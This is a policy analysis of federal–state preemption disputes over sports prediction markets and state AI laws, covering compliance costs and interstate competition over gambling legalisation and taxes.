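The CFTC has reversed its position on these contracts. In June 2024, under President Biden, it proposed a rule that would have treated contracts on sport as gaming and banned them. Under President Trump, the CFTC (2026) withdrew the proposal in February 2026 and has since supported the exchanges in court. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes lawsuits that the agency itself has brought, arguing that states have no authority over these markets. In late October the CFTC sued Utah, which bans all gambling. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies.

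The agency has also used its rulemaking power, issuing an interim final rule and a proposed rule on 9 October. The interim final rule, which took effect without the usual public comment, confirms that sportsbook wagers and casino games are not swaps. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*, gives 19 October as its effective date. The proposed rule would write event contracts into the definition of a swap. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the proposal's purpose as affirming that prediction markets are beyond the reach of states.

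The first rule answers the states' argument about Las Vegas. If the definition excludes sportsbook wagers, it can cover Kalshi without implying that every casino is breaking the law. The Third Circuit had anticipated a fix of this kind, noting that regulators excluded some consumer transactions from the definition in 2012. But the exclusion also makes the CFTC's position harder to explain. When two people risk the same money on the same game, whether each has bought a swap or placed a bet depends on where they did it, which the statutory definition does not mention.

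On 4 December the CFTC approved a third rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. It amends Rule 40.11 and adds an appendix on the subjects covered by the special rule, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). An investment newsletter, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), reports that the rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. According to the trade publication InGame, the agency argued when it proposed the change in June that Congress said the CFTC "may" ban contracts it finds harmful, so a rule that banned them automatically went beyond Congress's instructions.

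The December rule therefore removes the Ninth Circuit's second reason for ruling against Kalshi. Once it takes effect, Nevada can no longer argue that the CFTC's own regulations prohibit the contracts, and Judge Lee would have to answer the question he left open. The June version would have taken effect 60 days after publication, so the old ban may remain in force until February 2027.

The Ninth Circuit's first reason still holds after the December rule, which concerns when the CFTC may ban a contract. A contract does not become a swap because the agency has stopped banning it. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming, Draws Line on Micro-Bets* concluded in June that the proposal would not settle the preemption fight. Yang's *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case* describes the final rules as explicitly placing sports contracts under federal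 jurisdiction. The agency certainly takes that view, and the June proposal discussed it, but the rule that would place the contracts there is the October proposal on the definition of a swap.

If the CFTC adopts that proposal and judges accept it, Nevada will probably lose, because the Ninth Circuit has already held that state law gives way to federal jurisdiction over swaps. But Ohio and Tennessee would still win under the Sixth Circuit's alternative holding.

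### How much weight an agency's reading carries

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, the CFTC might have won this dispute because judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Ninth Circuit interpreted the definition of "swap" itself, holding that it could do so and that Nevada did not first have to bring a separate challenge to the CFTC's decisions.

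*Loper Bright* still lets Congress expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Judges then check whether the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. Dodd-Frank is such a statute, because it directs the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to "further define" swaps. This is the CFTC's best hope of defending the October proposal. But Congress gave the power to both agencies, so states could object to a definition that the CFTC issued alone. They could also argue that power to "further define" a term allows an agency to settle only doubtful cases. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, so states could argue that Congress would have used clearer language if it wanted to give the CFTC control of a betting market that dozens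 of states license and tax.

Judges give even less weight to an agency's opinion that the federal law it administers overrides state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about drug labels, the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that its approval of a label displaced state lawsuits. The agency had announced that view without giving states a chance to comment and after years of saying the opposite. The CFTC has invited comments on its proposals, but it too has reversed its policy.

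### The petitions before the Supreme Court

On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to take the case. So did the Cabazon Band, whose bingo hall led to the 1988 law on tribal casinos, and the NFL, which had spent years fighting New Jersey over PASPA. Vladeck counted three pending petitions in two of the appeals cases by early November.

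Kalshi has accepted that the appeals courts disagree, which is the usual reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. But in a brief filed on 7 December, it asked the Court to wait until the effects of the CFTC's new rule are clear, as ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026) reports. Delay suits the company because it has already won in New Jersey and may have a federal definition on its side by next year. The justices usually stop adding cases to their current term in January, so a short postponement could move the argument to the term that begins in October 2027.

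### The Justice Department and Colorado

The president's December 2025 order directed several federal bodies to act against state AI laws, and each needs its own legal authority to do so. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. The task force's first important case concerned Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by automated systems. xAI sued in April to block the act, arguing among other things that it compelled the company to express the state's views, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

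The department based its case on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado required companies to guard against systems that produce worse results for one racial group or sex than another, even without intent to discriminate, while exempting efforts to increase diversity. The department argued that this would push companies to treat people differently by race and sex, which the state may not require. This argument required no agency rule or preemption clause. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private equal protection suits that are important to the public.

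The constitutional argument against Colorado's duty is serious but narrow. Federal employment law has also restricted unintentional discrimination since the 1970s, and the Supreme Court upheld a similar approach to housing in 2015, though it warned against remedies that amount to quotas. A ruling that Colorado's duty was unconstitutional could endanger those laws too. Colorado replaced the act with SB 189 before the courts settled the question. The argument would not work against California's SB 53, which does not address race or sex.

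The order suggests that the task force challenge laws like SB 53 as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to show that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its benefits. That would be difficult to show because the law mostly requires companies to publish documents.

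The task force may also argue that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. It would have few regulations to cite against most of those laws, because Congress has given no agency general authority over AI.

### The FCC, the FTC and the broadband money

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which is to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, regulates telephone companies, broadcasters and cable systems under a 1934 statute that covers communication by wire and radio. AI models do not fall into any of these categories. The statute forbids states to block companies from providing telecommunications services, and the FCC could argue that some state AI rules slow the building of networks. That argument might apply to a law on AI in network equipment, but it would not apply to a safety framework for a chatbot.

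In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC, holding that an agency cannot override state law unless Congress has given it the power to act. In 2018 the FCC gave up its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, on the ground that it lacked authority to impose them. It also forbade states to adopt replacements. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban on state rules, reasoning that an agency with no power to regulate a subject cannot stop states from regulating it. The Ninth Circuit let California's 2018 net neutrality law stand in 2022. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit cited *Loper Bright* when it threw out a later FCC attempt to regulate internet providers the way it regulates telephone companies. If the FCC cannot regulate internet providers that way, it will struggle to regulate the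 AI models that send data over their networks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader power but a vaguer claim to override state law. Its statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, including AI. According to the order, a company that a state required to alter truthful outputs would have to deceive its customers, so it could not obey both state and federal law.

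No state law orders companies to lie to consumers. If one did, ordinary conflict preemption would probably defeat it without any help from the FTC. Under the FTC's own test, a practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Colorado's act told companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, and a lender that adjusts a credit model to comply has not necessarily told anyone anything false. The FTC Act also has no clause displacing state law, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. Under the order, the FTC would issue only a policy statement, which does not bind the public or the courts.

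The order also relies on federal funding. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but an agency can add only those that a statute allows. The Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised it. The 2021 broadband law gives the Commerce Department some discretion to approve uses of the money that further the programme's goals. But refusing a state its share because of a law on chatbots has little to do with connecting homes to the internet, and Congress considered a condition of this kind in 2025 and dropped it.

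| Federal body | Source of power | Does it expressly displace state law on the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC, on prediction markets | Commodity Exchange Act | Yes for swaps on exchanges, according to the Ninth Circuit, but courts disagree on whether sports contracts qualify |
| Justice Department, on AI | Constitution | No statute needed, but it reaches only laws that violate constitutional limits |
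| FCC, on AI | 1934 communications statute | No |
| FTC, on AI | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | No |
| Commerce Department, on AI | 2021 broadband law | No, and states can refuse the money |

None of the AI theories rests on a statute as strong as the CFTC's. That statute gives the agency "exclusive jurisdiction," a broad definition, a licensing system and an instruction to define the key term further, yet two unanimous panels ruled against the agency. The constitutional claims are the most promising because they don't depend on what Congress has said. They can remove individual laws that go too far, as the Colorado suit tried to do, but they cannot produce the single national standard that Trump wants.

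### What happens while the question is open

The administration can change how companies behave without winning in court. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* reports that exchanges listed an average of about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Applications for exchange licences more than doubled in a year, and most came from companies that wanted to run prediction markets.

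For now, companies can choose between a state regulator and a federal one for nearly the same product, and many are choosing the federal one, which has lighter requirements. A sportsbook needs a licence in every state where it operates, pays each state's betting tax, and follows each state's list of forbidden bets. An exchange needs one federal licence and can certify its own contracts. Kalshi accepts customers at 18, while most states with legal sports betting require them to be 21. DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest online sportsbooks, started prediction-market apps in December 2025 and offered sports contracts mainly in states that had not legalised online betting. Federal rules may become stricter as the business grows. The CFTC proposed tough limits on advertising to ordinary customers the day before it approved the December rule.

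Customers and companies are subject to different laws in different states. New Jersey cannot enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts, Nevada can, and in Utah the founders face felony charges. The law also varies for Kalshi's competitors. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) notes that a judge in Michigan refused in March to protect Polymarket, another exchange, from that state's regulators. The Third Circuit worried that state enforcement would restore a patchwork, but an uncertain federal claim has also produced one, and nobody can be sure which rules are valid.

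An AI developer cannot yet make the same move, because no federal agency offers a licence that would replace compliance with SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would come closest, since it would put developers under federal duties and free them from new state duties on the same subjects. Without a statute, a company would take a large risk if it stopped following a state law that federal officials had called preempted. Illinois could still fine it for breaking the state's ban on AI therapy, and a federal policy statement would be a poor defence if a judge disagreed with it. The next administration could also withdraw the statement, as the CFTC withdrew its 2024 proposal, and leave the company liable for what it had done in the meantime.

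## What does a patchwork of state rules cost?

Online betting companies spend significant amounts following different rules in each state, but much less than they spend on marketing. For frontier AI developers, the cost is probably small so far, because California, New York and Illinois have written nearly the same law. It could rise quickly if states required different things of the same model.

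"Patchwork cost" covers four burdens on a company. It has to learn what each state requires, which mostly means paying lawyers. It may have to adapt its product, for example by hiding a forbidden type of bet in one state. It may have to obtain much the same licence or audit several times. Two states may also impose duties that it cannot both obey, which can force it out of one of them.

### What a sportsbook needs to enter a state

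Online sports betting is legal in 33 American jurisdictions, and DraftKings operates in 27 of them, according to its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026). Each of the 27 has its own regulator. Before granting a licence, regulators typically examine where the company's money comes from, whether its software is secure and how responsibly it treats gamblers. Some also require directors, employees and certain shareholders to obtain licences.

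New York charged each company $25 million for a ten-year licence. A five-year licence costs $5 million in Massachusetts and $1 million in North Carolina, and Iowa charges $45,000 at the start. DraftKings also holds $500 million in surety bonds, a kind of financial guarantee, for the benefit of regulators. The bonds cost about $2.5 million a year at the 0.5 percent annual premium given in edgar.tools' *Leases, Commitments and Contingencies*.

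Many states also require betting companies to have a local partner. Their laws give a limited number of online licences, known as "skins," to casinos, tribes or racetracks, and a betting company has to make a deal with one of them to operate there. DraftKings depends on such a partner in most of its markets and acknowledges that this tends to raise its costs.

Then the company adapts the app, starting with geofencing. An outside supplier checks the customer's location through the phone, and if that service fails, the app cannot lawfully take bets. Mack explains in *Sports Gambling in the Post-Murphy Landscape* that rules on advertising, deposit limits and checks on whether customers can afford their bets also vary by state. The company has to file separate revenue reports and tax returns, and some states require it to keep servers inside their borders.

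Mack, a law student, writes that building a separate compliance system for each state substantially raises costs, but gives no figure. DraftKings told investors that entering a new jurisdiction takes "relatively minimal incremental spend" on technology. It had an incentive to say so, but its accounts are consistent with the claim. DraftKings spent $460 million on product and technology in 2025 and $674 million on general administration. Those two categories should include most of what it spends learning and adapting to state rules, along with much that it would spend anyway. Together they came to less than the $1.38 billion, or 23 percent of revenue, that it spent on sales and marketing. Payments to local partners are probably recorded elsewhere in the accounts, so this comparison leaves out one cost of the state system.

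Licence fees look small on the same scale. If all 27 jurisdictions charged New York's fee, DraftKings would owe $675 million, or $67.5 million a year over ten years. The yearly amount is about 5 percent of its 2025 marketing budget.

Direct conflicts between state rules are rare in betting because each bet takes place in one state, but prediction markets produced something close to one. Nevada's regulator warned that companies offering sports contracts in other states could be unfit to hold a Nevada licence. DraftKings and FanDuel gave up on Nevada in November 2025, a month before they launched their prediction apps.

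### Why two companies hold most of the market

FanDuel and DraftKings held more than 70 percent of online sports betting within five years of the 2018 ruling, and the four largest companies held about 90 percent, according to Front Office Sports' *ESPN, PENN Entertainment Looking To Break Sports Betting's Duopoly*. Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings CEO* later put the two leaders' combined share at roughly 77 percent and reported that several rivals had left the country because of high costs and stiff competition.

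The patchwork may reduce competition. A company that pays a fixed sum to enter each state needs many customers there to recover it, which favours large companies. Some states also limit competition directly by capping the number of skins or by choosing a single operator, as New Hampshire did with DraftKings. Those limits don't depend on states having different rules, since a national law could impose them too.

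The companies' earlier business suggests that the patchwork was not the main cause of their dominance. Both began in daily fantasy sports, in which customers pay to enter contests based on players' statistics. In the mid-2010s few states licensed these contests, so a company could serve most of the country on similar terms, yet the two still came to dominate the market. According to Senator Welch's office, when they tried to merge in 2016, federal antitrust officials found that the combined company would control more than 90 percent of the market, and the companies abandoned the deal in 2017. Fantasy contests favour large operators because more entrants mean bigger prizes, so a sportsbook market might have been less concentrated under the same light rules. Still, the two companies entered sports betting with millions of existing customers, while their rivals had to find customers from scratch.

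Rivals with plenty of money and licences failed to catch up. PENN Entertainment, a casino company, agreed to a $2 billion deal in 2023 to use ESPN's name on its sportsbook, which opened in seventeen states. The partners ended the deal in late 2025, and DraftKings is now ESPN's official sportsbook. Awful Announcing lists PENN, Disney, Fanatics and BetMGM among the companies that have spent billions challenging the two leaders.

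Marketing and the patchwork reinforce each other, however. DraftKings buys much of its advertising nationally because that is cheaper than buying it market by market. A company licensed in five states that did the same would pay to reach viewers in forty-five others who cannot open an account. The state system therefore makes a small company's advertising less efficient, which may hurt it more than the licence fees do. Senators Peter Welch of Vermont and Mike Lee of Utah alleged in a 2024 letter that the two leaders had also used their position to keep out new competitors. Customer lists and marketing seem to explain more of the concentration than differing state rules do, but nobody has separated the effects properly.

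### How states cut the cost without Congress

States have sometimes coordinated their rules on their own. In 1987 a group of small lotteries formed the Multi-State Lottery Association because none could offer a jackpot large enough to compete with the big states. Its best-known game, Powerball, began in 1992 and is now sold in 45 states. The states share one draw and one jackpot, although California bases the smaller prizes on ticket sales while the others pay fixed amounts. Each lottery sells tickets only in its own territory and keeps its own profits. States still set their own policy on matters that do not affect the draw. For example, Iowa and Louisiana sell tickets only to people aged 21 or over, while most states sell them at 18.

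Online poker had a similar problem. Poker players bet against one another, so a site needs enough people who want the same game at the same time. Delaware had fewer than a million residents when it signed the Multi-State Internet Gaming Agreement with Nevada in 2014. The agreement lets a licensed site seat players from different member states at one virtual table, while each state regulates and taxes play within its borders. New Jersey, Michigan, West Virginia and Pennsylvania joined later.

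The poker agreement solved only part of the patchwork problem. A site still needs a licence in every member state. Pennsylvania legalised online poker in 2017 but didn't join until 2025, so its players spent years in a smaller pool. The Justice Department's 2018 reading of the Wire Act put the agreement in doubt until a court rejected that reading. Sportsbooks cannot copy the agreement, because the act still forbids them to send bets across state lines.

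Regulators have also reduced duplication in less visible ways. Many use a common form for licence applicants' personal histories, and many accept technical standards written by Gaming Laboratories International, a private testing company. A sportsbook can then reuse much of its paperwork and testing, even though each state makes its own decision.

### The three frontier laws, duty by duty

Frontier AI laws have converged faster than betting laws did. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." The legislature then rewrote it to match California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois used the same template for SB 315. The table combines Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB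 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) with an analysis of the Illinois law by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| Duty of a large developer | California | New York | Illinois | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk framework and review it every year | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Overlap |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries | Overlap, except in format |
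| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overlap, but with three recipients |
| Report imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Overlap |
| Report other critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Differ |
| File a statement of ownership | No | Yes, every two years | Yes | Differ |
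| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Differ |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes | Differ |

These duties don't conflict. A developer that reports imminent dangers within 24 hours and all other critical incidents within 72 hours meets the deadlines in all three states. It can publish one framework, because the laws list the same ten topics. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" them and New York how it "handles" them, but Gluck doubts that the difference matters in practice. Companies may also put the required model reports in the technical documents they already publish with new models.

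A developer still has to deal with three state agencies and file two ownership statements. New York also divides the cost of its new office among the large developers, who are so few that each may pay a noticeable share. The Illinois audit is the largest extra duty. The auditor must have access to unredacted records, and the company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). No other state requires an audit, so for now companies pay for only one.

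Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Illinois also reserved AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, so Chicago cannot add its own rules. Connecticut has since used the same size thresholds in a law protecting employees of AI companies who report dangers.

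The three laws could still diverge. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's office can write regulations. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. A second state might require an audit that covers different subjects from Illinois's.

All three laws include a safe harbour that can reduce duplication by letting a company meet a state duty by following an equivalent federal standard. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois allows it more widely, but the federal standard must match Illinois's requirements on risk assessment and outside audits. A company that chooses the federal standard and then breaches it also violates Illinois law. States could also accept one another's audits, much as the poker states accept players from one another's sites.

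### What the published cost estimates measure

Reliable estimates of what the frontier laws cost a developer are hard to find, so people in the debate tend to borrow figures from related subjects. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year. It extrapolated from the cost of strict privacy laws, assuming every state had one. Only about twenty states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, and most of those laws are similar, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work.

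In 2024, in an economic assessment that state law requires for major regulations, California's privacy agency estimated that its proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Narrowing the rules later cut the estimate by roughly two-thirds, to about $1.2 billion. Both figures cover only one state's rules, so they don't include any cost of differences between states.

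In a 2021 study for the European Commission, researchers estimated that complying with the planned EU AI Act would cost about €29,000 a year for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks the Act would require, estimated the hours and multiplied them by wages. This method overstates the burden on a company that already does some of the work, as the CSIS study suggests frontier developers do.

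These figures mainly measure the cost of having rules. The case for a single national rule depends on the extra cost of following several rules at once, which is smaller.

### When one national rule beats several state rules

A calculation with invented numbers can separate the two costs. Suppose the rules cover five developers, and complying with one law costs each of them $2 million a year. If another state passes a similar law, each developer reuses its work and pays only $100,000 more a year. If the new law is unrelated, each pays another $2 million. For *n* similar laws, the industry's yearly cost in millions of dollars is 5 × (2 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1)).

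Suppose also that good rules cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and that extra state laws on the same subject add no further protection. The good rules then reduce expected losses by $40 million a year.

| Rules in force | Compliance cost ($ million) | Accident losses avoided ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar state laws | 11 | 40 | 29 |
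| Twenty similar state laws | 19.5 | 40 | 20.5 |
| Twenty unrelated state laws | 200 | 40 | −160 |
| National rule, equally protective | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| National rule, half as protective | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A national rule that protects people as well as the state laws is always better, but replacing three similar state laws with one saves only $1 million a year. If the national rule gave up more than 2.5 percent of the protection, the country would be better off keeping the state laws. A rule that replaced twenty similar laws could give up about 24 percent before that happened. If twenty states wrote unrelated laws, as supporters of the 2025 moratorium feared, even freezing the state laws without any federal rules would be better than leaving them in place.

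Today's frontier laws are closest to the first row. But the result depends heavily on the accident figures, and nobody knows the real ones. Someone who thinks publishing safety frameworks prevents almost nothing should prefer no rule, the cheapest option. The calculation also treats every difference between states as waste. Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* that such differences often reflect legitimate disagreement about what counts as a good result, and that nothing in the Constitution requires regulation to be efficient.

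Companies look mainly at the first column, so their opinion of a patchwork depends on the alternative. In 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko introduced the SAFE Bet Act, which would require states to get Justice Department approval for their betting rules. It would also ban betting advertisements during live games and limit customers to five deposits a day. Mack reports that the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade group, answered that federal intervention would undermine the states and their locally designed systems. Betting companies face one of the most varied sets of state rules in American business, but they prefer it to a strict national law.

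### Rules on use and rules on building

A company can change what its service offers from state to state, but not how it built the service. Since April 2026, FanDuel's app has offered a sportsbook in states that license one and prediction markets in states without legal sportsbooks, according to *FLUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), from FanDuel's parent company, Flutter. An AI company could similarly turn off therapy conversations for users in Illinois and leave them on in Indiana.

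Applying different rules in each state would be harder for AI companies than for sportsbooks. Sportsbooks verify each customer's identity and location because their licences depend on it. Many chatbot companies have only a user's approximate location, based on an internet address that the user can disguise, and stricter checks would mean collecting more personal data. Developers also sell access to their models to other businesses, which may not tell them where their customers are. Companies could manage this if a state accepted reasonable efforts, but a state that punished every mistake would push them towards applying its rule nationwide.

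A state's rules on building a model can affect users in other states because a developer normally trains one model for all its customers. If California required developers to leave a type of data out of training, a user in Florida would get the model trained without it. The developer could train a second version, but for a frontier model that would be extremely expensive. Moving out of the state may not free the developer from its rules either. New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, but Gluck notes that California's SB 53 has no comparable limit.

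The frontier laws concern how companies build models, but they avoid most of this difficulty because they mainly require documents. One published framework can serve all fifty states. State laws would conflict if they imposed incompatible requirements on the model itself. For example, the existing laws expect developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. If another state required developers to publish those weights for outside inspection, geofencing could not keep the files inside that state.

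Some laws fall between the two types. A state might forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm among children, which sounds like a rule on use. One company might comply with a filter it turns on only in that state, while another might have to retrain its model. The cost of such a law depends on whether the legislature lets companies comply by using a filter.

Nearly all the state rules that betting companies have adapted to are rules on use. Their experience is therefore decent evidence that AI companies can cope with differing state laws on therapy bots or deepfakes, but it offers almost no guidance on what would happen if several states told developers how to train their models.

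## Do states undercut one another, and does revenue bend their judgment?

States have undercut one another by legalizing betting, but not by taxing it less. Revenue does distort their judgment, since legislators tend to overestimate what gambling will earn and spend little on treating the harm it causes. In AI, states compete hard for data centers, and governors have blocked or softened several bills after companies objected. Even so, laws on frontier AI have spread from state to state, and the newest is the strictest. Federal officials have financial and political interests of their own in both industries.

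### How two states can both legalise betting against their own interest

Suppose two neighbouring states, East and West, are each deciding whether to legalise sports betting. In this invented example, legal betting by each state's residents would bring in $60 million a year in tax and cause $70 million a year of harm, such as addiction and unpaid debts. A state with no neighbours would keep its ban, because legalising would leave it $10 million a year worse off.

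But residents can cross the border. If East alone legalises, visitors from West add $15 million to East's tax revenue, while West bears $20 million of harm from their betting and collects no tax from it.

| | West keeps its ban | West legalises |
|---|---|---|
| **East keeps its ban** | East 0, West 0 | East −20, West +5 |
| **East legalises** | East +5, West −20 | East −10, West −10 |

If West keeps its ban, East gains $5 million by legalising (60 + 15 − 70). If West legalises, East loses $20 million by keeping its ban but only $10 million by legalising too. East does better by legalising in either case, and so does West. Both therefore legalise and lose $10 million each, although they would both have been better off if both had kept their bans.

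A race to the bottom happens only if harm exceeds tax, as it does here by $10 million, and the gap is smaller than both the visitors' tax and the cross-border harm. If tax exceeded harm, both states would legalise because it suited them, and nobody would have reason to complain of a race. If harm at home were $100 million, the gap would be $40 million and neither state would legalise.

The border effect also appears outside the table. Bettors have to be in a state where betting is legal only while placing the bet, and sportsbooks tell out-of-state customers so. In 2019, before New York allowed online betting, New Yorkers bet $837 million in New Jersey, nearly 20 percent of New Jersey's total, according to a consultants' study cited on the New York State Senate's website.

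*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026) used national data on consumer spending and credit reports, and found that after a state legalised, betting also rose in nearby counties of states that had not. Within 15 miles of the border, the increase was about 14 percent of the increase in legal counties, and it faded to roughly zero by 60 miles. Late loan payments in the border counties rose by more than half as much as in legal ones. That seems too large for such a small rise in betting, and the paper is preliminary, so the betting estimate is more reliable. Goss and Mangrum conclude that a state that holds out bears some of the harm from betting but gets none of the tax revenue, which can push it to legalise even where the harm exceeds the revenue.

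### Did lotteries and sports betting spread this way?

Lotteries offer the longest record. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, studied the 48 contiguous states from 1964 to 1986. They estimated the chance that each state without a lottery would adopt one in a given year, based on its income, religion, budget and election calendar, and on how many bordering states already had a lottery.

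States were much more likely to adopt a lottery if their neighbours had one. For an otherwise average state with a weak budget in an election year, the estimated chance of adoption was 2 percent if no bordering state had a lottery, 6 percent if two did and 30 percent if six did. States were also much more likely to adopt one in the year of an election for governor than in the year after, presumably because lotteries were popular. The estimated chance was also higher when a state's budget was weak, but this difference was not statistically significant, so budget stress may have had no effect.

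Later research mostly agrees. Coughlin, Garrett and Hernández-Murillo (2006), in *The Geography, Economics, and Politics of Lottery Adoption*, reviewed the literature and found only two studies in which a neighbour's lottery made no clear difference to whether a state adopted one. They judged the evidence that budget stress led to adoption to be limited at best. Lutter (2011), in *The Adoption of Lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007*, extended the period studied by two decades and found that budget trouble helped explain the early lotteries but not the later ones. Neighbours influenced states with liberal governments but had no significant effect on conservative ones. A large evangelical population made adoption less likely over the whole period.

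These results fit a race, but a state may also copy its neighbour because the idea seems to work. Berry and Berry pointed out that legislators can learn how a lottery works from a neighbour's, and can more easily defend one to voters. The evidence of a race is stronger where legislators talked about money crossing the border. Before North Carolina adopted its lottery, its residents were spending an estimated $100 million a year on Virginia's, and Coughlin and colleagues report that legislators and residents wanted to keep such spending in the state.

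Sports betting spread much faster than lotteries, which took about four decades to reach 42 states. After the 2018 ruling, seven states besides Nevada were taking sports bets by the end of the year, according to *Gambling with State Budgets* (Coombs, Madonia and colleagues, 2026). The Tax Foundation, a think tank on tax policy, now counts 40 states and the District of Columbia.

States could have legalized betting quickly without competing with one another, because the ruling freed them all on the same day, smartphones made betting easy to offer, and the same few companies lobbied in one capital after another. But New York legislators openly argued that their state was losing money across its border. In 2019 Senator Joseph Addabbo, who had written a bill to allow online betting, complained that money New Yorkers were betting in New Jersey "could be coming to New York to help our students,"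 as the New York State Senate reported. Governor Andrew Cuomo had resisted online betting but changed his position in January 2021, when the pandemic had left a large budget shortfall.

The states that held out longest also fit the model fairly well. Goss and Mangrum simulated legalization in each of the 20 states without online betting in early 2025. Missouri would have gained the most revenue for each additional resident behind on a debt, because its two largest cities border states where betting was legal and many residents were already betting across the border. Missouri's voters approved betting in 2024 by fewer than 3,000 votes. Most Californians live far from any state with legal betting, so holding out costs California little. Its voters rejected two betting measures in 2022 despite one of the most expensive ballot campaigns in American history. Utah, where religious opposition to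 gambling is strong, has stayed out although it borders Nevada.

### Why taxes did not fall

States do not seem to compete for betting companies by cutting taxes, as they do for factories. According to the Tax Foundation, rates range from 6.75 percent of sportsbook revenue in Iowa and Nevada to 51 percent in New York, New Hampshire, Oregon and Rhode Island. Several states have raised their rates, and between the foundation's 2024 and 2025 tables three rates rose and none fell.

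| State | Old rate on online betting | New rate | Year of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 10% | 20% | 2023 |
| Illinois | 15% | 20% to 40%, depending on the company's revenue | 2024 |
| Maryland | 15% | 20% | 2025 |
| Louisiana | 15% | 21.5% | 2025 |
| New Jersey | 13% | 19.75% | 2025 |
| North Carolina | 18% | 23% | 2026 |

The Ohio figures come from Front Office Sports, those for Maryland and Louisiana from InGame, and North Carolina's from the Tax Foundation. Illinois's top rate applies to annual revenue above $200 million, according to Taft's *Illinois’ Wagering Woes*. In 2025 Illinois also added a fee on every bet, which a Tax Foundation specialist told Front Office Sports was the first of its kind he had seen.

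Geofencing explains most of this, because it prevents a sportsbook in New Jersey from serving customers in New York. A customer in Manhattan can bet legally only through companies that pay New York's rate, and few customers will travel to New Jersey for slightly better odds. New York therefore collected more than $1.3 billion in 2025, over a third of the national total, without driving away the largest companies. High rates nearby also give a state room to raise its own. Grady notes in *New Jersey Gaming Tax Increases* that New Jersey's new rate still looks competitive next to 36 percent in Pennsylvania, 50 in Delaware and 51 in New York. New Jersey's governor had proposed 25 percent, so legislators did hold back somewhat.

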